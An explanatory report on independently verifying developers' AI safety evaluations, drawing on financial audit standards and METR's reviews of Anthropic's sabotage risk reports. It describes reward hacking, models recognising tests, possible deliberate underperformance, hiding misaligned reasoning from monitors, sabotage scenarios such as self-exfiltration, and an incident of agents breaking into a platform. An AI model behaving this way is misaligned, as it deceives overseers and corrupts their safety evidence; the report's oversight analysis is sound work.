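# Independent verification of AI safety evaluations commissioned by the developer

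## What a commissioned safety evaluation claims, and what there is to verify

Developers of the most capable AI systems test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and use the results to decide whether to release the models. Kumari reported in November 2026 that much of this testing stays inside the companies (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). A safety evaluation is commissioned if the developer runs it or pays another party to run it, and independent verification means that someone outside the company checks it.

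Three parties have a stake in a commissioned safety evaluation: the developer, which makes a claim about its model; the examiner, an outside person or body that checks the claim; and the people who have to act on the claim but cannot test it themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers in this last group. It argues that a developer knows its model best but also competes on speed and market position, which can put pressure on its safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early. Outsiders may be free of that conflict but usually lack the developer's access to the model.

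OpenAI named four outside examiners in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, METR will look at alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Only Transluce will look for gaps in evaluations that OpenAI itself carried out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts outside evaluators as independent only if they can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence,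 and have the means to run the tests again.

### Evaluations and risk reports

Adan and colleagues define an AI evaluation as an empirical assessment of a model or system to establish its safety properties, capabilities and risks. In the simplest kind, evaluators send the model harmful requests and record whether it refuses. In red-teaming, people actively try to get around the safeguards. Capability tests measure whether the model can do something dangerous at all, and the evaluator sets tasks and counts successes.

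The count depends on how the model is tested as well as on the model itself. Current models use tools and work through many steps, so OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats the "harness" as part of what the evaluator is testing. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model. The count also depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best possible performance through prompting, tools, further training and computing power. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may also change its behaviour.

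Developers publish the results of safety tests on newly deployed models in model reports, also called system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives third-party scrutiny of the methods as one reason for publishing them. A risk report is the developer's written argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes one every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In it, Anthropic must set out the threats it considered, the evidence on what each model can do and tends to do, and the protections in place. It must then use these to determine the level of risk for each threat and overall, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but points out that the reports still rely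 largely on self-reporting.

### One result, six claims

Take an invented case. A developer gives its new model 200 dangerous-capability tasks. The model completes 22% of them, which is 44 tasks. The developer's threshold for withholding release is 25%, or 50 tasks, and it concludes that release is safe. Anyone who accepts that conclusion accepts six claims:

1. The tested model is the released one.
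2. The test ran as described.
3. The developer computed the score correctly.
4. Elicitation was strong enough.
5. The tasks measure the danger.
6. The threshold justifies the conclusion.

One thing to verify is which version of the model was tested, because training produces many saved versions, called checkpoints. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had both the final checkpoint and a version labelled "railfree", apparently one without the usual guardrails. Testing a version other than the one released can be right, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to perform it. But the 22% then applies to a model that won't be sold, and the developer still has to explain how it relates to the one on sale.

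Verifying that the test ran as described means checking the exact prompts, tool access, retries and computing budget, and whether the tasks worked. Some tasks are unsolvable because a file is missing or the grader checks for something that isn't in the instructions. If 24 of the 200 tasks were broken in this way, the model solved 44 of the remaining 176, or 25% rather than 22%. Contamination can instead raise the score, because the model may be remembering answers that appeared in its training data.

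Scoring an evaluation often requires judgement. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's time horizon came out at roughly 13 hours on a first pass. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, where a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the intended work. Counting only the legitimate successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, although the first figure contained no arithmetic error.

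The elicitation claim is harder to verify because it concerns what the model would have done under better conditions. In cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a tenfold increase in the model's token budget (the amount of text it may process and produce) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. In the invented case, a relative gain of 14% would raise the score from 22% to the threshold. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability result as a lower bound, because a third party with a better harness or more computing power can exceed it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim made without a statement of the elicitation applies only to one test configuration.

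Models may also deliberately score below their ability. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where a high score might lead to the removal of its knowledge or block its deployment, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, against 0% in the comparison samples. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

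Whether the tasks measure the danger depends on facts outside the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry association of AI developers, notes that a quiz on pathogens may measure general microbiology knowledge rather than the ability to build a weapon, and that a hacking puzzle may reward skill at puzzles rather than at real attacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues, also distinguishes ability from propensity, since a system's ability to finish a task is little evidence of when it would attempt it.

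The invented result of 22% is six tasks below the 25% threshold. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of a larger class, the standard error is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 200), or about 2.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 16% to 28%, which includes the threshold. Even with a result of 5%, the report would need to justify treating 25% as the point where danger begins. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* found in June 2025 that companies usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety. Anthropic's risk reports must now include such reasoning, though it may still be poor.

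Real thresholds are often much less clear-cut than 25%. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to such automation. It also concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Someone verifying a claim about such a threshold has no single percentage to recompute.

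### Three kinds of checking

An examiner can check the six claims by method review, re-performance or independent derivation. A method review checks whether the procedure, evidence and reasoning behind a result are sound, without reproducing the result. Re-performance repeats the original procedure on the same object to see whether it gives the same result. In an independent derivation, the examiner reaches its own result, using its own tests, assumptions or model, then compares it with the original.

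The Frontier Model Forum calls re-performance "replication testing" and independent derivation, where outsiders apply their own methods, "open-ended assessment". Its "methodology review", which covers the design of the tests, and its "holistic review", which covers the argument from the results to the safety conclusion, are both forms of method review.

| Claim | Method review | Re-performance | Independent derivation |
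|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the released one | Only through version records | Only if the examiner can identify the model it runs | Avoids the question if the examiner tests the released model |
| The test ran as described | Partly, from logs and transcripts | Yes | No |
| The developer computed the score correctly | Yes for the scoring rule; for the total, only with the raw results | Yes, but a faulty scoring rule repeats its fault | Indirectly |
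| Elicitation was strong enough | Can find obvious weaknesses | No | Can refute it; can support it only in part |
| The tasks measure the danger | Yes, as expert judgement | No | Yes, with different tasks |
| The threshold justifies the conclusion | Yes, as a check of the reasoning | No | Only if the examiner makes its own risk estimate |

Re-performance gives the most tangible confirmation but covers the smallest part of the argument. If an examiner reruns the 200 tasks and the model solves 45, that agrees well enough with the original 44, because models vary from run to run. The examiner now has good reason to believe that the test ran as described and that the score is about right. But it has learned nothing about elicitation, because it used the developer's prompts and budget, including any weaknesses in them. The developer could truthfully announce that an outsider had confirmed its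 22% score, and readers could easily take this as confirmation that the model was safe.

An independent derivation can do more, but it is better at refuting the developer's result than at confirming it. If an examiner builds a better harness and gets 31%, the developer's elicitation was too weak, and the case for release fails by the developer's own threshold. A result of 20% could mean that the developer was right or that the examiner was less skilled at handling this particular model. Agreement supports the developer's result only when the examiner's attempt was at least as strong as the developer's.

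Method review is the only one of the three that can assess the conclusion without a new experiment, which is sometimes impractical. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI described how, before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers could repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. Their recommendations changed the final training procedure. However, the reviewers worked from records OpenAI had supplied, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch errors that only show up when someone runs the test. An examiner who cannot run the test has to trust either the records or a representation, which is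 a formal statement by the developer that something is true. How much an examiner may accept on trust depends on how much confidence it intends to express. Auditors distinguish limited assurance from reasonable assurance, which rests on more evidence.

### The same problem in company valuation

Company law has long dealt with similar figures, such as the price in a squeeze-out, where a majority shareholder compulsorily buys the minority's shares for cash. The majority sets the price and gains if it is low. An appointed expert examines the price, but the minority loses its shares even if it objects. As with the 22%, an interested party has produced a figure that relies heavily on judgement and that others must accept.

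A simple company valuation shows where judgement enters. If a company will earn 10 million a year indefinitely, and the valuer discounts future money at 10% a year, the company is worth 100 million. At 8% it is worth 125 million. Anyone can check the division, but that doesn't help a shareholder who thinks 10% was the wrong rate. The choice of rate plays the same role as elicitation in an AI evaluation, and an examiner can either review the valuer's reasons for the rate or derive a separate one.

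The comparison has one large gap. A share price can often be tested against a market, and former shareholders can ask a court to review what they received, but an estimate of the risk from an AI model usually has neither check. There is no market in the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon, and courts don't routinely review whether an estimate of 22% should have been 31%. Courts may still get involved once something has gone wrong, but by then people have already relied on the safety claim. In November 2026, for example, ITPro reported that California had sued OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident the state's attorney general called one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

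## How audit standards choose between testing a method and producing an independent figure

Financial auditors choose every year between testing a company's method and producing their own figure, because company accounts contain many estimates, such as how many of a bank's loans will go bad or how many of a manufacturer's machines will come back for repair. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries use, covers these estimates in International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 540 (Revised). The Philippine standards council (AASC) reprinted the full text in its *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2019). Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow a similar standard, *AS 2501*, from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under either standard, the auditor decides whether an estimate is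 reasonable under the accounting rules and does not have to prove it correct.

### Three ways to audit an estimate

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 machines under warranty. It expects 4% of them to need a repair costing 500 each, so it records a liability of 200,000. The auditor can check this estimate in three ways, alone or in combination.

**Testing how management made the estimate** is a method review. The auditor checks the sales figure and the repair cost against the company's records, asks why management chose 4%, and repeats the multiplication. ISA 540 divides this work into the method, the significant assumptions and the data. The auditor must also look at how management settled on one figure when several were possible. Repeating the multiplication is a small piece of re-performance, but neither standard treats it as a separate response, presumably because checking the arithmetic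 gives the auditor little evidence about the 4%.

**Developing an independent estimate** is an independent derivation. The auditor may build a different model or put new assumptions into the company's model, for all or part of the estimate. If similar machines fail 6% of the time, the auditor gets 300,000 instead of 200,000. In this example, the auditor changes only the failure rate and still relies on the company's sales figure and repair cost. Under AS 2501, the auditor must test those two figures just as it would in a method review, and must have a reasonable basis for the 6% rate.

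**Using later events** means checking an estimate against what happens after the year-end but before the auditor signs its report, such as repair claims arriving. ISA 540 gives the example of a company that sells its whole stock of a discontinued product shortly after the year-end. That sale may be enough to establish what the stock was worth. Under AS 2501, the auditor must assess whether the event reflects conditions on the date of the estimate, which becomes less likely as time passes.

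An independent estimate can be a range, but the range may include only amounts that the auditor has evidence for and considers reasonable. With failure rates of 5% to 7%, the range is 250,000 to 350,000. The company's figure of 200,000 is below the range, and under ISA 540 the error is the difference between that figure and the nearest end of the range, which is 50,000. If the auditor had chosen a single figure of 300,000 instead, the error would be 100,000.

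### What makes an auditor choose one

Neither standard ranks an independent estimate above a test of the company's method. ISA 540 suggests testing the method if last year's estimates proved accurate, if the estimate covers many small and similar items, or if the accounting rules prescribe how to make it. An independent estimate may suit cases where the company's process has performed badly, its internal controls are weak, or the auditor has good alternative assumptions or data. Evidence from later events suits estimates that resolve quickly, such as staff bonuses paid just after the year-end.

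ISA 540 requires the auditor to check the company's track record by comparing its earlier estimates with actual outcomes or later re-estimates. The auditor uses this comparison to judge how far to trust the company's estimation process this year, not to blame management for things it couldn't have known.

Estimation uncertainty, the imprecision that no amount of care can remove, calls for more persuasive evidence, but not automatically for an independent figure. If management has not dealt with the uncertainty properly, the auditor first asks management to do more, for example by showing how the result changes under other assumptions. If the response is inadequate, the auditor must develop its own estimate or range as far as practicable. Even then, auditors may not take over management's responsibilities, because they would be auditing their own decisions.

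Auditors must also do more work when management may be biased. ISA 540 describes managers who work out a reasonable range for each of several assumptions and then always pick the most favourable end. If a valuation multiplies three assumptions together and each is 10% below the middle of its range, every choice is defensible on its own, but the valuation is 27% lower than it would be using the midpoints (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). Auditors must therefore consider such choices together as well as one by one.

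Auditors can be biased too. PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (May 2025), a guidance paper by staff at the US regulator, warns that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. ISA 540 forbids auditors to design their tests to favour confirming evidence. IAASB's *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026) notes a stronger "stand-back" requirement, under which the auditor weighs the supporting and contradicting evidence together at the end.

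The standard still leaves much to judgement. The IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) reports that respondents to a consultation thought that the revised standard had strengthened audits but that auditors still had trouble choosing an approach, developing their own estimates and using experts. An AI examiner who copied the standard would probably have the same problems.

### When the figure comes from an expert

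Companies often hire specialists to value property, pensions or legal claims. Auditors call such a specialist a management's expert. Under ISA 500, as reproduced by TaxGuru, an Indian tax site, an auditor who uses the expert's work as evidence must evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, understand the work, and evaluate whether it is appropriate as evidence. Under ISA 540, the expert's assumptions become management's own once management uses them, so a company's 4% failure rate would still be its own assumption even if an engineer it paid had suggested the figure.

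The auditor can also hire its own expert under ISA 620. It must then check whether the expert's findings are reasonable and consistent with the other evidence, and examine the assumptions, methods and important source data behind those findings. Someone who played a significant part in preparing the company's figure may be unable to act as the auditor's expert, because safeguards may not be enough to make that person objective.

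The distinction applies well to AI. A red-teaming firm that a developer pays to produce results for its system card is like a management's expert. Even if its work is excellent, it is part of the commissioned evaluation, and someone else still has to verify it. A biologist who helps an outside examiner judge a pathogen test is like an auditor's expert, and the examiner has to check the biologist's work too.

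### Which versions apply in late 2026

ISA 540 (Revised) applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2019. The IAASB will consider possible changes to it in December 2026. AS 2501 applies to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Auditing Accounting Estimates in the COVID-19 Environment* (2020).

ISA 500 remains in force. The IAASB published a proposed replacement in August (IAASB, 2026), with comments open until 15 December. It aims to finish the final text in the last quarter of 2027, according to its work plan (IAASB, 2026).

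Amendments to ISA 620 that IAASB (2026) published in January explicitly forbid an auditor to use an expert who lacks the necessary competence or whose objectivity is too seriously threatened. They apply to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for a company that reports by calendar year they first affect the audit of its 2027 accounts. Similar amendments to ISAE 3000 (Revised), the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information, apply to engagements beginning on or after the same date.

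### What the examiner's conclusion promises

An accountant who gave assurance on an AI safety claim would probably work under ISAE 3000, which offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant states a positive conclusion: "In our opinion, the company has complied, in all material respects, with" the stated criteria. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and writes that, based on that work, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company has not complied.

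An examiner who had only read a developer's summary and spoken to three of its engineers could truthfully report that nothing had come to its attention, which is how limited assurance conclusions are worded. A hurried reader may take this to mean the same as a reasonable assurance conclusion. ISAE 3000 requires limited assurance to be meaningful to its users, but that still allows a wide range of effort, so readers have to check the description of the work to judge how far to rely on the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues have proposed separate AI Assurance Levels for AI audits.

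The level of assurance does not depend on whether the auditor reviews a method or derives a figure. An auditor can give reasonable assurance on a warranty estimate purely by testing how management made it, if the evidence is strong enough. A hasty independent estimate would not support reasonable assurance.

Both conclusions contain the phrase "in all material respects". An error is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors set a threshold for this as an amount of money before they start, often around 5% of profit before tax for a profitable company. If that profit is 10 million, they might set materiality at 500,000, and the 50,000 error in the warranty estimate would not be material on its own.

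Even reasonable assurance is high rather than absolute. Auditors test samples, depend partly on company records and can miss a well-hidden fraud. Yet much of the public assumes a clean audit report means that the accounts are exactly right, nobody has stolen anything and the company is financially healthy. Auditors call this mismatch the expectation gap. An AI developer that advertises an "independently verified" evaluation invites the same misunderstanding.

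### Signed statements and missing evidence

Auditors can't find everything in documents, so ISA 580 requires them to obtain written representations from management. For an estimate, management may have to state that its significant judgements took account of all the relevant information it had. An AI developer could usefully make an equivalent statement that it has disclosed every run of the test, including any that scored above 22%, because an outsider would otherwise find this hard to establish.

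Under ISA 580, a written representation from management is never sufficient evidence by itself for the matter it covers. It is useful partly because a named person has to sign it and may hesitate if it's false. If management refuses to confirm that it has met its basic responsibilities, including giving the auditor all relevant information, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

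ISA 705 covers evidence that the auditor cannot get. If management imposes the restriction, the auditor must:

1. ask management to remove it;
2. if management refuses, tell the people who oversee management, usually the board, and look for another way to get the evidence;
3. if there is none, judge how much the missing evidence could matter.

If the possible effect of missing evidence is material but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" that part. If the effect could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor must resign where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. By the same rule, an AI examiner that never received the test transcripts would have to say so in its conclusion, not only in an appendix.

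### Auditing the 22%

In the invented AI case, the developer reported 22% against a threshold of 25%. Under ISA 540, an auditor may test different assumptions behind an estimate in different ways, and it makes sense for an examiner to do the same here.

Examining the developer's method should be enough to check how the test was run and scored, if the examiner gets the raw records. The examiner would then find the 24 broken tasks and correct the score to 25%. The examiner should also ask how the developer produced the records. ISA 540 warns that where a company processes large volumes of information electronically, checking the figures may not be enough, and the auditor may also have to test the controls over the system. If the developer's software silently dropped failed or repeated runs, the score could be wrong even if all the remaining transcripts were genuine.

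AS 2501 treats an assumption as significant if, for example, small changes to it greatly affect the result or it is open to manipulation or bias. Elicitation meets both criteria. The examiner should first ask the developer for a sensitivity analysis, such as the scores at double and quadruple the computing budget. If the developer has none and won't produce one, the examiner has good reason to run its own test.

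Suppose the examiner tries several reasonable set-ups and gets a range of 24% to 33%. By the ISA 540 rule, the error in the developer's 22% is only 2 percentage points, the distance to the nearest end of the range. But most of the range lies at or above the threshold, so the evidence no longer supports the claim that the model falls below it. If the range were 15% to 35%, it would include the developer's figure, but the examiner would have learned very little. Under ISA 540, auditors who get a very wide range should reconsider whether they have enough evidence, and the examiner should do the same before reporting that its result is "consistent with" the developer's.

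The review of past estimates may be the most useful procedure to borrow, and it takes little work. An examiner could compare the developer's scores for its last few models with the scores outsiders later achieved with the same models. If outsiders regularly scored ten points higher, the examiner should not rely on a review of the developer's elicitation method this time, however well written the documentation is.

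Later events can help in the same way, but the examiner has to check which tools were involved. If a user gets 31% a month after release with tools that already existed on the test date, the developer's elicitation was too weak. If the user needed a tool released after that date, the result doesn't show that the original test was poor, but it does show that the safety conclusion is out of date. That matters just as much to anyone deciding whether to keep the model on sale.

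### What does not transfer

Financial audits and AI safety evaluations differ most in their criteria. An auditor judges an estimate against accounting rules that neither the auditor nor the company wrote. ISAE 3000 also requires suitable criteria before an engagement can be accepted, meaning criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. In AI, the developer usually writes the threshold, chooses the tasks and decides how much effort to put into them. An examiner can confirm that the developer followed its own policy even if the policy is bad.

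Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves, not just validate the company's choice. That would stop developers from choosing easy tests, but it would also give AI auditors a power that financial auditors don't have. Two competent examiners might then reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Published criteria from a third party would be better, though for many dangerous capabilities nobody yet knows enough to write good ones. The IAASB isn't close to writing such criteria. In 2026 it considered adding AI assurance to the technology matters it follows, and its staff are still gathering information on what kinds of assurance engagement exist outside finance and sustainability.

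Materiality doesn't transfer directly to AI evaluations either. In accounts, an error of 50,000 reduces profit by the same amount wherever it occurs. With a capability threshold of 25%, an error of three percentage points changes the decision if the score is 22% but not if it is 5%. An examiner could set materiality by the distance to the threshold, which is six tasks in the invented case. This works only if the threshold makes sense, and it can't work if the threshold is a verbal description, like Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

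Later events may also come too late to be useful. A bank with a million loans soon learns whether its loss estimates were accurate, and it can correct them in next year's accounts. A model might help with one catastrophic attack or with none, so a first year without an attack is weak evidence that the risk estimate was right. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't take them back. The tested system may change long before useful evidence arrives. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. Financial auditors report on a fixed date or period, so they rarely need such provisions.

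### What ISO certificates cover

Standards for testing and certification bodies fill some of these gaps. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish three such standards that AI evaluators may mention.

| Standard | Whom it covers | What conformity shows | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The laboratory is competent and impartial for the tests within its scope | Whether those tests measure the danger, and whether the safety conclusion follows |
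| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that validate or verify claims | The body works competently, consistently and impartially | Whether the criteria for the claim are good ones |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | The body is competent to audit a company's AI management system | What any particular model can do |

ISO/IEC 17029 is the standard closest to commissioned evaluations. It distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use or outcome is plausible. A claim that the model completed 44 of 200 tasks can be verified, while a claim that release is safe can at most be validated. The detailed rules for each kind of claim come from a separate programme. If that programme doesn't mention elicitation, a verifier could follow it correctly and never examine how the model was elicited.

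ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, deals less directly with the model. It sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. To certify a company, an outside auditor checks that it has and uses procedures for assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting problems. This is useful because a company without such procedures is unlikely to keep good test records, but certification does not depend on the model's score in a safety evaluation.

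## Reviewing a developer's methods and reasoning

When auditors test how management made an estimate, they work from the company's own figures and explanations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) did much the same in three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and one review of OpenAI's safety tests. It published all four reviews, describing what it received and where it disagreed.

### The October 2025 review of Anthropic

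In summer 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. By sabotage it meant misaligned actions, which a model takes on its own against its developer's intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its nine scenarios included a model hiding weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and relied on three general claims about Opus 4:

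1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even if someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

The evidence ranged from test scores to observations of the models in use, so an examiner had to go through the argument, because rerunning one test could not have confirmed the conclusion.

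According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the official work began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report. The draft included the passages Anthropic planned to hide from the public and the text that would replace them. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also supplied sample data from its alignment tests and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed Anthropic's autonomy threshold. It let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

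METR also read an unredacted draft critique of the report by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team. Such a critique is valuable to an outsider with limited time because the people who wrote it know the company's systems and can point to the weak places.

METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of ten assumptions that its assessment was likely to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. The assumptions included:

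- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests at any point in its training.
- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.
- METR had enough access and information to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen.

Auditors call answers like these written representations. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers, so the public knows very little about them beyond the questions.

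To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The interview gives the answers some support, but one employee is unlikely to know the truth about all ten assumptions.

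METR asked Anthropic five more questions, and Anthropic answered some in writing and some in calls. The questions covered the accuracy of the monitors that watch the model for bad behaviour, a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions, the growth in computing effort between models, training pressure on the model's written reasoning, and whistleblowing. Anthropic shared evidence on the monitors and the persona. It said it had received no whistleblower reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage.

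METR scored each major claim on three dimensions. "Adequacy of information" measured whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly and left no gaps that it could easily have filled. "Analytical rigor" measured whether the reasoning supported the claim, and "agreement" measured whether METR believed the claim. METR also graded each objection. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant issue cast real doubt on a claim but left the main conclusion standing, and a critical issue was likely to affect the main conclusion. METR could therefore agree with a claim despite a significant flaw in the reasoning behind it.

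An earlier version of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version has 9 and 3. Anthropic had dealt with some of the objections by revising its report or by answering them in conversation, though a few of the issues in the final version were new. These three significant issues remained:

- A model might learn during training not to write down misaligned goals, so their absence from its reasoning proves less than Anthropic thought.
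- It might also recognise a test without any visible reasoning, which would weaken the alignment tests.
- Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, mainly sabotage of safety research and poisoning of training data.

METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It relied partly on its experience with earlier models and on the limited abilities of Opus 4.

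### What the questions caught and what they left open

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The method fails if the model has learned in training to leave such signs out. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may keep cheating but stop mentioning it.

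Anthropic first answered on the checklist that the training pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR later attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside Anthropic. The correction was directly relevant to the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning, and METR obtained it without running a test. However, it depended on Anthropic investigating honestly and reporting an unwelcome result. If Anthropic had repeated its first answer, METR would probably have had to accept it.

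Anthropic used estimates of "effective compute" to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between its earlier model Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computation a model would have needed to reach its performance if the algorithms had stayed the same. Anthropic first gave METR little information about the calculation. It later explained more of the method and told METR whether Opus 4's final score on a programming test fitted a projection from early in its training, but METR still could not directly verify the estimates.

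METR judged that the only redacted material that mattered to its assessment was these estimates and the details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The public could not see the figure for the size of the jump between models, and METR could not check it, so the public had to take it on trust.

### The March 2026 review

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR began its official review on 11 February 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the full report, including five passages hidden from the public, and again received a draft of the internal counter-review. It could now comment directly in Anthropic's document, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent its draft back after two weeks, whereas the 2025 review took about ten weeks from start to publication. The 2026 review doesn't mention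 an assurance checklist or staff interviews, so METR apparently got more answers than in 2025 but had fewer ways to test them.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two major disagreements with the reasoning.

METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment tests. These tests relied on artificial scenarios, including honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave when it seems safe to do so. METR expected that models could recognise the scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it changed the results. While measuring time horizons, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models.

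The other disagreement was about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could, with better tools, substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. But its system card showed that three had first called this likely and two had called it already possible. METR understood that all five had changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up, and thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

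METR learned some things only through private correspondence. Anthropic had published a score for Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, but it told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

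Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of its training environments, so its staff had done a basic check of those environments by hand. Partly for this reason, METR downgraded an issue from significant to minor. This is a sensible use of confidential information, but Anthropic's report did not include the explanation, so its readers could not have understood the change.

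METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Auditors would call this evidence from later events. It made METR's conclusion more reliable but did not strengthen Anthropic's argument, and an examiner working before release would not have had it.

Anthropic revised its report in response to the draft review and sent METR the new text on 3 March, so METR published a review of each text. The second version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drops two significant and six minor issues but keeps both major disagreements. One of the two significant issues was that Anthropic had mainly considered misalignment arising from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, although other stages of training could also cause misalignment.

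METR (2026) recommends the review of the February text because that review covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing both versions is better than what was done in October 2025, when readers learned how many issues had disappeared but not what all of them were. Without the first version, a developer could submit a weak draft, let the examiner find the faults, and publish a report that seemed to have needed little correction. The examiner would also be grading a text it had helped improve.

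### The May 2026 review

METR's third review covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that AI might automate research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated research in any field was therefore very low. The model had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests for autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

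For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the survey questions and summaries of its follow-up conversations with the five employees. It also shared another internal review and some results from its monitoring of the pace of AI research.

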